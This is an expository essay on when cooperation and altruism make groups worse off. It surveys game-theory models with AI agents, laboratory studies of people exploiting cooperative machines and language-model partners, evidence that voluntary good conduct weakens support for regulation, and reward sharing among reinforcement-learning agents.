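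Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Under the first two policies, players began to contribute only when r reached about 5, just as they would without AI agents. Under the third, this threshold fell to

(k + 1)/(ρk + 1),

where k is the number of neighbours and ρ is the share of them that are AI agents. With four neighbours, half of them AI agents, it is about 1.7.

The agents that always contributed did no harm in this model. Each contribution was worth more to the group than it cost, and people did not free ride more than before. But only the central player's earnings counted in each game, so nobody's score included what the AI agents paid. The mimicking agents also had an unrealistic advantage because they always knew what the player was about to do.

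### When people copy the machines

Hintze and Adami's players never copy the AI agents, but Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) assume in *Discriminatory or Samaritan* that people do. In their model, people play the donation game once with each partner. "Samaritan" AI agents cooperate with everyone, and "discriminatory" agents cooperate only with people who cooperate.

Defecting saves a person the cost c in every encounter with another human or a Samaritan, so Samaritans give people no financial reason to cooperate. They help only as role models, since a defector looking for someone to copy may pick a Samaritan and, if β is low, may well copy it even though it earned less. Discriminatory agents do give people a financial reason to cooperate, but they never set a cooperative example for a defector, because they defect against defectors.

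For a very large population in which everyone meets everyone, Booker and colleagues' equations lead to a simple comparison. All the humans end up cooperating if Samaritans make up at least

1 − e^(−βc)

of the population, or if discriminatory agents make up more than c/b of it. (The first formula follows from their full expression. The shortened version they print contains a slip.) With a cost of 1, the shares needed are:

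| Intensity of selection β | Samaritans | Discriminatory agents, benefit 2 | Discriminatory agents, benefit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

Samaritans therefore do better when people give payoffs little weight, and discriminatory agents do better when people give them a lot. Smaller numbers of Samaritans still have some effect. When they make up a fifth of the population, about 15% of the humans cooperate at β = 1, but fewer than 1% do at β = 5. Booker and colleagues describe a society with a low β as slow-moving and cautious about change, but one could equally say that its members copy almost anyone, which is a less reassuring basis for a policy.

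People in this model would nearly all defect if there were no AI agents, so Samaritans can hardly make matters worse, but they can do so where people already cooperate conditionally. Suppose half the population in the earlier ten-round game consists of machines that always cooperate, while the humans play tit for tat and copy only strategies that earn more. Everyone earns 30 per partner. A human who starts to defect earns 31, and the advantage over tit for tat grows as others follow. Once all the humans defect, they again earn 30 each, but the machines earn only 15. The average falls from 30 to 22.5, and the machines' owners bear the whole loss. If the machines had also played tit for tat, no human would have gained by defecting.

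### Generous offers and strict refusals

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, extended this work to the *ultimatum game*. A proposer offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. In the model, proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers accept either offer or insist on half. The 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers copy successful people or machines in their own role.

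Song and colleagues compared AI proposers that always offer half with AI receivers that always reject any offer below half. The strict receivers were much better at making humans fair. With β at 0.1, one strict receiver was enough to make both human proposers and human receivers fair, whereas one generous proposer made only the human proposers fair. With β at 100, generous proposers had no effect on their own, however many there were, while about 58 strict receivers sufficed. A mixture of the two types also worked if there were 58 in total.

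A generous machine offers half even to people who would accept less, so it doesn't reward people for being willing to reject low offers. A strict receiver, by contrast, rejects low offers and leaves the proposer with nothing. Song and colleagues also designed a proposer that offers half only to receivers who would reject less. It did better than both other types in most settings and required fewer machines when selection was strong. However, like the discriminatory agents of the earlier model, it needed advance information about what each human would do.

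These results concern fairness, not social welfare. An accepted offer pays out the whole sum whether it is a tenth or a half, and a rejected offer pays out nothing. Strict machines make the people who receive offers better off, but they raise the total payout only if they prevent more rejections than they cause.

### Copying, mutation and who meets whom

The effect of Samaritan AI depends mostly on whether people copy machines. If the humans in Booker and colleagues' model didn't copy the machines, Samaritans would have no effect on them, as in Hintze and Adami's simulation. The models can't show whether people actually copy machines. Song and colleagues mention evidence that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, and the laboratory experiments in the next section test this directly.

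The copying rule also matters when all the players are human. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models players on networks, where each one meets only its neighbours. If players imitated each other in pairs, unconditional cooperators always died out. If they instead switched to whichever strategy would do best against their neighbours' current strategies, unconditional cooperators could survive alongside defectors, extortioners and two kinds of reciprocators, but only if the temptation to defect was large or some players had many more neighbours than others.

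Networks made less difference to Booker and colleagues' AI agents. On a square grid and on a network with a few highly connected members, Samaritans again produced a lot of cooperation when β was low and very little when it was high. But the researchers placed the AI agents at random, and expect that putting them in the most connected positions could change the outcome considerably.

Mutation determines how often each strategy enters the population. In the simulations in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), the same game led to cooperation or to defection depending on how often strategies mutated, how quickly players were replaced and how much they remembered. Fudenberg and Imhof showed that even when all mutations are rare, their relative rates affect the outcome. In the ten-round example above, if mutants that always cooperate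 appeared only a tenth as often as the others, the population would spend about 17% of its time defecting instead of 66%.

The choice of strategies can also bias a model's results. García and Traulsen object that two of the three strategies in the classic cycle are cooperative, so cooperation would be more common than defection even if payoffs hardly mattered. When they included all eight strategies that consist of a first move and a response to the partner's last move, reciprocity still produced cooperation, but somewhat less of it.

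They report a larger effect in models of reputation, where people help those in good standing. If everyone judges others by the same well-chosen norm, cooperation is common. If people can also differ in how they judge, cooperation collapses. People who act alike but judge differently earn the same, so their norms drift, just as unconditional cooperators drift into a population playing tit for tat.

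## Laboratory experiments with people

The theory predicts that altruists will punish free riders less than others do, and that unconditional cooperators will encourage others to exploit them. Researchers can test both predictions on people. Since at least 1960, psychologists and economists have had volunteers play the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, usually for small sums of money. More recently they have replaced some of the players with machines.

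### Do altruists punish less?

Carpenter, Bowles and colleagues (2009), in *Strong reciprocity and team production*, had 172 students at the University of Massachusetts play ten rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each student received 25 tokens and joined a randomly chosen group of four or eight. Each token put in the common pot returned either 0.3 or 0.7 tokens to every member, depending on the session. After seeing what the others had contributed, a student could punish any of them by spending one token to take away two of theirs. Contributions rose from an average of 45% of the tokens in the first round to 54% in the last, whereas without punishment they usually decline.

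The researchers inferred each student's disposition from how the student played. Altruism was the amount a student would contribute after a round in which the others had given nothing, about ten tokens on average. Reciprocity was how much more a student gave for each extra token in the others' average contribution, about 0.4 tokens.

Students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment, while those whose reciprocity was one standard deviation higher spent 0.31 more. The effect of altruism was small and the estimate imprecise, ranging from 0.06 to 0.15 depending on how the researchers weighted the students. The measure is also debatable, because someone who gives ten tokens every round out of habit scores as an altruist with no reciprocity, and may punish little because she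 pays little attention to the others.

Gächter and Herrmann (2011), in *The limits of self-governance when cooperators get punished*, ran public goods games with 566 younger and older people in urban and rural Russia. Hwang and Bowles report that participants who contributed more punished low contributors significantly less, even after controlling for what others contributed, how much less the target contributed than the punisher, and the participants' backgrounds. However, large contributions are only a rough sign of altruism, since people may also contribute to avoid punishment.

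Hwang and Bowles cite both findings in support of their model, along with evidence for its assumption about why people punish. Fudenberg and Pathak didn't tell players about the punishments they had received until the experiment was over. People punished free riders anyway, so they can't have been trying to improve anyone's behaviour. When Falk and co-authors had people play a game only once, with punishment costing the punisher as much as the target, 60% of cooperators still punished defectors.

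None of this shows that a group is worse off because altruists punish less. Altruists also contribute more. Carpenter and colleagues measured altruism by contributions, so in their study this is true by definition. A group with more altruists has less punishment but more contributions, and we can't tell from the correlation between altruism and punishment which matters more.

Punishment also cost these groups more than it gained them. When a member spent half a token to take a token from a free rider, the group lost 1.5 tokens. The free rider then contributed about 0.13 tokens more in the next round and, because contributions tend to persist, about 0.21 more in total. Even in the most productive groups, those of eight with a return of 0.7, where each contributed token raised the group's total payoff by 4.6, the extra contributions were worth only about one token. Carpenter and colleagues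 judge punishment more favourably, but they compare the team's benefit only with the punisher's cost and leave out what the free rider loses.

The threat of punishment may still do more good than harm, if people who fear it contribute more without anyone having to punish them. But in Russia, Gächter and Herrmann found that people contributed no more when punishment was possible than when it wasn't, in part because they punished high contributors too. In Carpenter and colleagues' groups, free riders gave more after being punished, while people who had contributed more than average gave less. An altruist who doesn't punish in such a group probably does little harm.

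### Do steady contributors get exploited?

In pairs, more cooperative people often make the group worse off. *Suckers or Saviors?* (Weber and Murnighan, 2008) recounts several early experiments with the prisoner's dilemma. In Solomon's experiment (1960), participants found partners who always cooperated puzzling, and exploited them. Lave (1965) found that people cooperated with such a partner at first but tended to stop once they realised that the partner would never retaliate. Deutsch and co-authors (1967) found that turning the other cheek eventually led to more defection than conditional cooperation did.

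Weber and Murnighan thought that larger groups might be different. When several people are unsure what to do, someone who contributes every time may persuade the rest that contributing is normal. They called such a person a *consistent contributor*, who behaves like an unconditional cooperator, though not necessarily for the same reasons.

They first looked for consistent contributors in data from two earlier experiments with groups of four. In one, each player could keep 60 cents or give it up so that every member, including the giver, received 40 cents. Nine of the 35 groups had at least one player who contributed in all six rounds. In the last four rounds, the other players in those groups contributed 1.96 times on average, compared with 1.34 times for players in the remaining groups.

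In the second experiment, economics students could contribute any part of their money. Those who shared a group with a consistent contributor gave about 30% of it in the last six rounds, and those who didn't gave 13%. The difference appeared only when contributions were fairly productive, and not when each token contributed returned just 0.3 tokens to each member.

These comparisons can't show what caused what, because people are more likely to keep contributing when those around them do. Weber and Murnighan therefore had groups play 20 rounds of the first game, with a consistent contributor planted in some groups. In one experiment, the other members of those groups contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with about 7 in groups without a plant. In another, they contributed in about 11.1 rounds, compared with about 4.

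The comparisons exaggerate the effect because Weber and Murnighan set aside groups that had no plant but where a consistent contributor (or, in one case, a nearly consistent one) emerged anyway. This removed one group of six in the first experiment and five of nine in the second. They were the most cooperative groups, and leaving them out undoes the random assignment. With them included, participants in groups without a plant contributed in about 8.3 rounds in the first experiment and 8.9 in the second. The plant still appears to have helped, by one or two rounds out of 16, but the two experiments had only 14 and 20 groups, so chance could easily account for differences of this size.

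There is no sign, however, that people gave less because they could count on someone else to give. Each contribution cost the giver 20 cents and brought the other three players $1.20 between them, so a consistent contributor added a dollar a round to the group's total if the others didn't change what they gave. The group would have ended up worse off only if the others had cut their giving a lot in response, by more than one contribution a round between them.

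In the first set of data, consistent contributors earned less on average ($7.45) than the others in their groups ($8.08), but both earned more than people in groups without a consistent contributor ($5.93). Players in these games could not punish each other, so the results don't show what happens when a consistent contributor also chooses not to punish free riders.

### Taking advantage of machines

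Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked in *Algorithm exploitation* whether people treat a cooperative machine as well as they treat a cooperative human. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and told each one whether the partner was a human or an AI agent. The agents cooperated exactly as often as human players had in the same game.

In their *trust game*, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and nothing for her partner. The researchers also used the prisoner's dilemma and two related games. In *chicken*, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the *stag hunt*, a player whose partner cooperates earns the most by cooperating too. About 400 people played the trust game, and about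 200 played each of the others.

| | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI agent to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust game, second player** | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| **Chicken** | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| **Stag hunt** | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected machines to cooperate about as much as humans, but they were more willing to exploit machines. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain this, because in the stag hunt, where a player can beat a cooperative partner only by giving up money, the difference between how people treated machines and humans was small enough to be due to chance. In another game, designed so that the partner had taken a risk purely to be kind, 43% of people returned the kindness of a human and 22% that of a machine. People who exploited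 a machine also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

In the trust game, a human who trusts another human gets 70 points about three quarters of the time, or roughly 53 on average, which is more than the 30 points from ending the game. A machine that trusts a human averages only about 24, less than it would get by ending the game. Its cooperation still raises the two players' combined total from 60 points to about 114, but the human gets all of that increase and some of the points the machine would otherwise have had. Karpus and colleagues point out that machines that learn from such treatment may stop cooperating. Each side would then get 30 points.

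In these experiments, people treated a machine worse than an equally cooperative human. Because the machines were no kinder than the human partners, the results do not show that kindness makes exploitation more likely. In most versions nobody received the machine's points, so exploiting it made no person poorer. In follow-up experiments, some participants learned that the machine was earning money for an institution. They still exploited it in the trust game, though the results for the game of chicken were less clear.

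The effect also depends on where people live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of second players cooperated with a machine and 66% with a human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rates were almost identical, at 42% and 41%. Before the study, the researchers predicted that Japanese participants would exploit machines too, though possibly less than Americans did. Japanese players who exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

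### Language models as partners

An AI agent often acts for someone who bears the consequences. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision, but a real person always received the partner's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% of people cooperated when a person made the partner's decision and 49% when ChatGPT did. In the trust game, the share of first players who trusted their partner was 74% when a person decided and 62% when ChatGPT did.

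People cooperated less with the machine even though this cost another person money. Unlike Karpus and colleagues' participants, these people also expected less kindness from the machine, so caution may explain part of the drop. When they didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards a person.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with different dispositions. In the experiment, 1,152 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before choosing. The partners were either people or language models given one of three instructions. "Cooperative" agents tried to help the human, "selfish" agents pursued their own payoff, and "fair" agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for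 their own.

Participants cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and least with selfish ones. Cooperative agents always kept their promises to cooperate, while fair agents sometimes broke theirs. Yet participants broke their promises to cooperative agents more often than to fair ones.

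Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a more cooperative partner makes people behave worse. But less human cooperation does not necessarily mean a lower total payoff, because the cooperative agents cooperated more than the fair ones did. It is also unclear why people cooperated more with the fair agents. Human cooperation was highest with agents that broke a few promises, but the agents also differed in what they wrote, and participants' cooperation was more closely related to how intelligent they thought an agent was than to how trustworthy they found it.

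### Do people follow a machine's example?

In some of the evolutionary models, machines that always cooperate help only if people copy them. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) comes close to testing this. In two experiments, 4,171 American adults played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simple program and then ten more with a new human partner. The researchers told some participants that the program was a person, and randomly chose whether it always cooperated, always defected, played tit for tat or moved at random.

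People cooperated more with a program that always cooperated than with one that moved at random. But people who knew their partner was a program cooperated less than those who thought the same program was human, and the gap widened over time. This agrees with Karpus and colleagues' American results, and in this experiment the partner actually did cooperate unconditionally.

The program's behaviour also affected how people treated their next partner. Suppose someone would cooperate with the next partner half the time after playing one that moved at random. Harrell and Traeger estimate from the first experiment that this person would cooperate about 65% of the time after a partner that always cooperated and 76% after one that played tit for tat. In the second experiment the figures were 62% and 66%, and both effects faded within a few rounds. The effects were about as strong when people knew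 the first partner was a program as when they thought it was human.

This supports the idea that a machine can set an example, although people carried over a general willingness to cooperate rather than copying a strategy. It doesn't favour unconditional cooperation, because tit for tat appears to have set at least as good an example and is harder to exploit. However, people who knew their partner was a program cooperated less with the next human, whatever the program did. Harrell and Traeger attribute part of this to lower empathy, which people reported as soon as they learned that their first partner would be a bot.

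### Cooperation within groups, conflict between them

People who cooperate with each other may harm outsiders by doing so. Suppose two groups of four compete for a prize that gives each member of the winning group 100 points. Members can spend points on the fight, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of all the spending. The spending produces nothing. If everyone is selfish, each group spends a total of 25 points in equilibrium. This total is the same for any group size, because each member weighs spending one more point only against the increase in her own chance of winning 100.

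If members have an altruism weight α towards their own group and ignore the other, each also counts the prize for her three teammates. The group's spending then rises to

25(1 + 3α).

With α = 1, each group spends 100 points, and neither is more likely to win than before. The total payoff of all eight people falls from 350 to 200. The harm in this example comes from caring about some people and not others. If they gave the same weight to everyone, including their rivals, each group would spend 25(1 − α) points, which is zero at α = 1.

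Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game*, studied such contests in the laboratory. Theory predicted that selfish players would spend the same amount whether the rivals were individuals or groups, and whether or not group members could punish each other. But individuals spent more than predicted, groups spent substantially more than individuals, and groups whose members could punish each other spent more still. Punishment discourages people from holding back from a joint effort, which is useful when the effort produces something of value, but in this experiment it increased wasteful spending.

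Groups may spend extra because their members care about one another, but members may also enjoy winning or copy one another. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) later used a prisoner's dilemma to measure how prosocial each participant was, and separately observed how participants behaved in a conflict between groups. They concluded that the conflicts stemmed from *parochial altruism*, a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group at the expense of outsiders. As in Carpenter and colleagues' study, participants' dispositions were measured rather than assigned, so other traits of prosocial people may also have affected how they fought.

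### What the laboratory leaves out

The longest of Weber and Murnighan's games lasted 20 rounds. One of the experiments they drew on took a month, but its participants made only ten decisions. In all of these games people knew which round would be the last, whereas the theory of repeated dealings mostly concerns people who may always meet again. A session of an hour or two is also too short to show slow effects, such as a person failing to save for forty years because a sister will help, or a habit of unconditional cooperation drifting through a population.

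The stakes are also small. In Karpus and colleagues' American experiments, exploiting a trusting partner earned a participant an extra 60 cents. People may be more careful with larger sums, or more tempted by them. The punishments cost a few tokens and had no consequences after the session, while someone who confronts a colleague or a neighbour may have to live with the result for years.

The greatest difficulty is that researchers can't assign dispositions to people at random. They can plant a contributor, program a partner or instruct a language model, and then observe how everyone else responds. This shows how one cooperative member affects ordinary people, but most of the theory is about what happens when all the members of a group become more altruistic. To test that, researchers could at least measure people's altruism in advance, form groups that differ in it, allow punishment in every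 group and compare total payoffs after subtracting the cost of punishing. The groups might still differ in other ways, because altruistic people may also be more patient, more trusting or better at working together.

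## Survey, voting and field evidence: does voluntary good conduct weaken support for rules?

In a laboratory game, the experimenter usually decides what the rules are. Elsewhere people have some say in the rules they live under, and what they ask for may depend on how well others already behave. If most households save energy without being told to, a tax on energy can seem unnecessary. This weakening of support for rules is the *crowding out of institutions*. (Economists also study the reverse, in which rules or payments weaken people's willingness to behave well.)

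Good conduct harms a group in this way only if it makes the problem look smaller and so reduces support for a binding rule by enough to block it. The rule must also be one that would have done more good than the voluntary effort, typically because it would have bound the people who never behaved well.

Suppose ten factories each release 10 tonnes of waste a year into a river. Each tonne does £3,000 of damage to the town downstream, and a factory can avoid releasing a tonne for £1,000. A law that costs £20,000 a year to enforce would make every factory cut its waste by 7 tonnes.

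| (thousands of pounds a year) | Tonnes released | Damage | Cost of cuts | Enforcement | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts, no law | 100 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Six factories halve their waste, no law | 70 | 210 | 30 | 0 | 240 |
| Law | 30 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 180 |

If all the owners are selfish, the river is filthy, the town passes the law and the total cost is £180,000. If six owners care about the town and halve their waste, the river looks tolerable and the town doesn't pass the law. The other four factories go on releasing 10 tonnes each, and the total cost is £240,000.

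In practice a law is rarely certain to pass or fail. Say it has a 60% chance if nobody cuts voluntarily, which makes the average cost £228,000. If voluntary cuts reduce that chance to 50%, the average cost still falls, to £210,000. The cuts raise the average cost only if they push the law's chance below 20%. If the law had less than a 50% chance to begin with, they can't raise the average cost, however much support they destroy. Whether good conduct does harm by weakening support for a rule therefore depends on how much it weakens that support and how likely the rule was in the first place.

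### People who have already done their bit

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan suspended most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") urged people to turn off lights and use less air conditioning. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan. Half filled in a checklist of energy-saving actions they had taken. The rest either read a description of the campaign or read nothing about it. All then said whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Stanford News reported in *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions...* (2017) that those who had filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, and more likely to say that individual actions mattered more than the government's.

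Werfel randomly assigned the checklist, not the energy saving. The two halves of the sample had presumably saved about the same amount of energy, and differed only in whether they had just been thinking about their energy saving. The result therefore doesn't show that a country would support a carbon tax less if its people saved energy than if they wasted it.

In a follow-up, Werfel sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Support for government action fell the most among those who ticked the most boxes. But people who save a lot of energy differ from others in many ways, so ticking more boxes may not have caused the larger drop.

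Other follow-ups tested what produces the effect. Support for the tax did not fall significantly when Werfel asked about a single easy action, such as recycling one item in the past week, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. But people who said recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. Werfel's explanation is that people felt they had done enough. He also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves turned people against the tax, but the results were inconclusive.

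The psychologist Susan Clayton, who was not involved, suggested to Scientific American that people don't want to do more than their share while others free ride. This is a slightly odd reason to oppose a carbon tax, since a tax makes the free riders pay too.

A 13% drop in support would change the outcome only of close votes. It would cut support for a tax from 60% of voters to about 52%, still a majority, but a tax that started with 53% would fall to about 46% and lose.

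A New Zealand study found a similar effect. Researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks" (small rural holdings) and told some of them that individual action to save energy and reduce waste was important for the climate. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, this message lowered support for climate policy and was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy. That fits the idea that people withdraw support from a rule when they think someone is already dealing with the same problem. The published paper, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support for national climate change policy* (2022), notes that this could do harm because national policy can often reduce emissions by more than household measures can.

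Other researchers have looked for the effect and mostly not found it. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, concluded that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. It reduced support in some cases, but only when the researchers described the policy as imposing costs on individuals and not on industry. This may help to reconcile the studies. Households can see that they are paying a higher carbon tax or petrol price, and someone who has just listed her own sacrifices may feel that others should make the next ones.

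Reminding people of their past good conduct can also have opposing effects on the same person. Karine Lacroix and colleagues surveyed Americans three times in 2021 and 2022, in samples of about 1,000 to 2,500 people. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary, *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior*, people reminded of what they had already done to limit climate change were more inclined to think it was enough, but also saw themselves more as environmentalists. The first belief is a reason to oppose further rules and the second a reason to support them, so the net effect could easily vary with how a question is worded.

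Support for rules may depend more on people's beliefs about how others behave than on their memories of their own behavior. In two surveys, of 610 and 270 people, those who thought others were doing too little were more supportive of environmental policy. The river example depends on this link, because the town loses interest in a law when it sees the factories behaving better.

Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies*, advises campaigners to describe household actions as steps towards the larger goal of limiting climate change. This is one remedy if good deeds weaken support for rules by making people feel they have done enough.

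### The promise of an easy fix

Merely hearing of a painless alternative can weaken people's support for a rule, even before anyone has done anything good. In six experiments, researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding on a carbon tax of $40 a tonne. Some could also choose a *nudge*, a measure that steers people without forcing them. The nudge would enrol households with green electricity suppliers unless they opted out. These participants could choose both policies.

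In the first experiment, with 201 people, 70% chose the tax when it was the only option and 55% when the nudge was also available. In a later experiment, which stressed how much the tax would raise prices, adding the nudge reduced support for the tax from 45% to 26%. Support did not fall when the nudge was about pensions, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a school of public policy, more than half of whom had worked on policy themselves. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% supported it, compared with 59% of those who considered the nudge first.

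Participants on the whole rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although it would reduce emissions far less. The last experiment tested whether better information would help:

| What people considered | Support for the tax |
|---|---|
| The tax first | 70% |
| The nudge first | 60% |
| The nudge first, with a note that it would do little | 72% |
| The nudge first, with a note that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | 73% |

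Either piece of information alone removed the effect, and neither significantly changed support for the nudge. People could evidently favour both policies once they knew that the nudge would achieve little or that the harder policy could cost them less.

These experiments are indirect evidence about good conduct, because the green electricity scheme is itself a government policy and nobody in the experiments saved any energy. The experiments do suggest why good conduct might weaken support for rules: people would like to believe that a problem can go away without much sacrifice, and they overrate whatever seems to make that possible.

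### Companies that regulate themselves

Companies have an interest in seeming to solve a problem before the government does. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this weakens support for regulation among the people who most often demand environmental rules: voters, environmental activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on strict regulation when companies took fairly modest steps of their own.

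In one example from Malhotra (2019), researchers asked people whether the government should ban plastic packaging for food and drink, then described voluntary schemes and asked again. The schemes varied in whether companies promised containers with 70% recycled content (a "deep" scheme) or 30% (a "shallow" one), and in whether all or half of the companies took part.

In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation won in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 4% when every company joined a deep scheme, and to 16% when every company joined a shallow one. The shallow scheme reduced their success rate by about four fifths as much as the deep one, but produced much less recycling.

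A fall that large could make voluntary effort harmful. Suppose all ten factories on the river cut 3 tonnes each, which costs the same in total as six of them halving their waste. If this reduces the law's chance from 68% to 16%, the average cost rises from about £218,000 to £230,000. But the simulations are based on survey answers, and a legislature also deals with lobbyists, courts and other business. Asking the same people twice, with a voluntary scheme described in between, may also have drawn more attention to the scheme than news coverage would.

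Good conduct by companies does not always weaken public support for laws. In two studies published in 2019 on practices like sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, researchers found that a company's announcement of a practice could increase support for making it compulsory. The effect varied with people's politics. Support may rise because the announcement tells people that a problem exists or shows them that solving it is affordable.

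Going without the law can even be a good thing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can get a law only by organising politically, which is costly. Companies can prevent this by cutting pollution enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

To see how everyone might gain, suppose the town would have to spend £40,000 a year on campaigning to get and keep its law. With the law, the town bears £150,000, made up of £90,000 in damage, £20,000 for enforcement and £40,000 for campaigning. The factories bear £70,000, so the total is £220,000. Suppose instead that the factories agree among themselves to cut 50 tonnes. The remaining damage is £150,000, so the town gains nothing by campaigning. The factories spend £50,000, and the total falls to £200,000. The river is dirtier than under the law, with 50 tonnes of waste instead of 30, but the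 town is no worse off and the factories are better off. Maxwell and colleagues find that pre-empting a law can raise welfare for this kind of reason, because nobody has to pay for the political fight.

The argument depends on the town knowing what it is giving up. If the factories had cut only 30 tonnes, a well-informed town would have campaigned, since £210,000 of damage is more than £150,000. Voluntary effort did harm in the original example because the residents were too easily satisfied (or could not organise). The packaging and carbon tax experiments both suggest that people are often too easily satisfied.

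Field evidence supports part of the model. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies reduced their releases of toxic chemicals when membership of conservation groups rose, which the researchers took as a sign that regulation had become more likely. So companies do respond to the threat of a law, but the finding doesn't show that their restraint prevented one. It also suggests that their good conduct could lapse if people stopped asking for rules.

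Self-regulation may also just postpone a law. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* presents a model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. The e-cigarette maker JUUL stopped selling sweet and fruity flavours in shops, which Malhotra saw as an attempt to avoid a wider ban. In January 2020 American regulators still moved to take most flavoured cartridges off the market, though not menthol ones.

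No study appears to have tested whether voluntary safety commitments by AI companies weaken support for regulating them.

### Groups that vote on punishment

Unlike survey respondents, players in some public goods experiments have to live with the rules they choose. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach reported an experiment in which 84 people played 30 rounds. Before each round, players chose between a community where members could punish and reward each other and one where they could not. At first only about a third chose the community with sanctions. Contributions in the other community then fell to almost nothing, and by the end more than nine in ten people were choosing the community with sanctions.

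Arhan Ertan, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2009) let groups vote on whom their members could punish. Most groups eventually voted to allow punishment of low contributors, and none ever allowed punishment of high contributors. As a result, contributions and earnings were high. Voting thus kept members from punishing generous contributors, which did much damage in Gächter and Herrmann's Russian groups.

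In both experiments, people came to accept sanctions with experience. This doesn't show that a group whose members cooperate from the start would never see the need for them. Players in the first experiment could also see that people in the other community were earning more, so their own community's failure may not have been why they changed their minds. Neither experiment tested crowding out, which would require making some groups more cooperative than others before they chose.

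A cooperative group might also be right to vote against sanctions. In the game with four people who have ten tokens each and a pot that doubles, each person ends up with 10 + c tokens if everyone contributes c. A system that makes everyone contribute all ten tokens but costs each member 3 tokens to run would leave each with 17. A group whose members already give 8 tokens each should turn it down, because they get 18 each without it, but a group whose members give 4 should adopt it, because they get only 14.

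The more cooperative group loses by its choice only if its cooperation doesn't last. Contributions usually decline in groups without punishment, and once they drop below 7 tokens, the members would be better off with the system. If members can vote again next round, they lose little. If setting up the system takes years, or if free riders have gained a veto in the meantime, members could lose more from the delay than they saved by cooperating without the system at first.

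Researchers could test this by planting a consistent contributor in some groups, as Weber and Murnighan did, and then letting every group vote on sanctions. If the groups with a planted contributor voted for sanctions less often, the researchers could withdraw that person and see how long the others took to change their minds.

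## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers can make every software agent in a group more altruistic and run the experiment again, which they can't do with people. They usually train the agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent starts by acting more or less at random and receives a number, its *reward*, after each action. A learning algorithm makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected, and less likely if it led to less. After millions of steps, the agent may have learned a good strategy that nobody programmed.

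Designers make such agents prosocial through *reward sharing*, in which an agent with altruism weight α trains on its own reward plus α times the others' rewards. At α = 1, every agent trains on the group's total reward. Social welfare is still the sum of the agents' rewards before sharing.

The altruism weight α determines what the training rewards, but not what the agents learn. A group with a high α may do badly because its agents never find the behaviour that would earn the most shared reward. The agents may also learn well and still get stuck, like the three altruistic drivers on their detours, because none of them can increase the shared reward by changing its behaviour alone. Better training could fix the first problem but not the second.

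### Finding out what one's own action did

Sharing rewards makes it harder for agents to work out which actions produced a reward, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose 100 agents each decide at random whether to pick an apple, and everyone's reward is the total number picked. Picking an apple raises the total by 1, but the choices of the other 99 agents typically move it by about 5 in either direction. An agent rewarded only for its own apples would learn at once that picking helps. With the shared reward, it would need roughly 400 rounds to be fairly sure, and this number grows in proportion to the size of the group.

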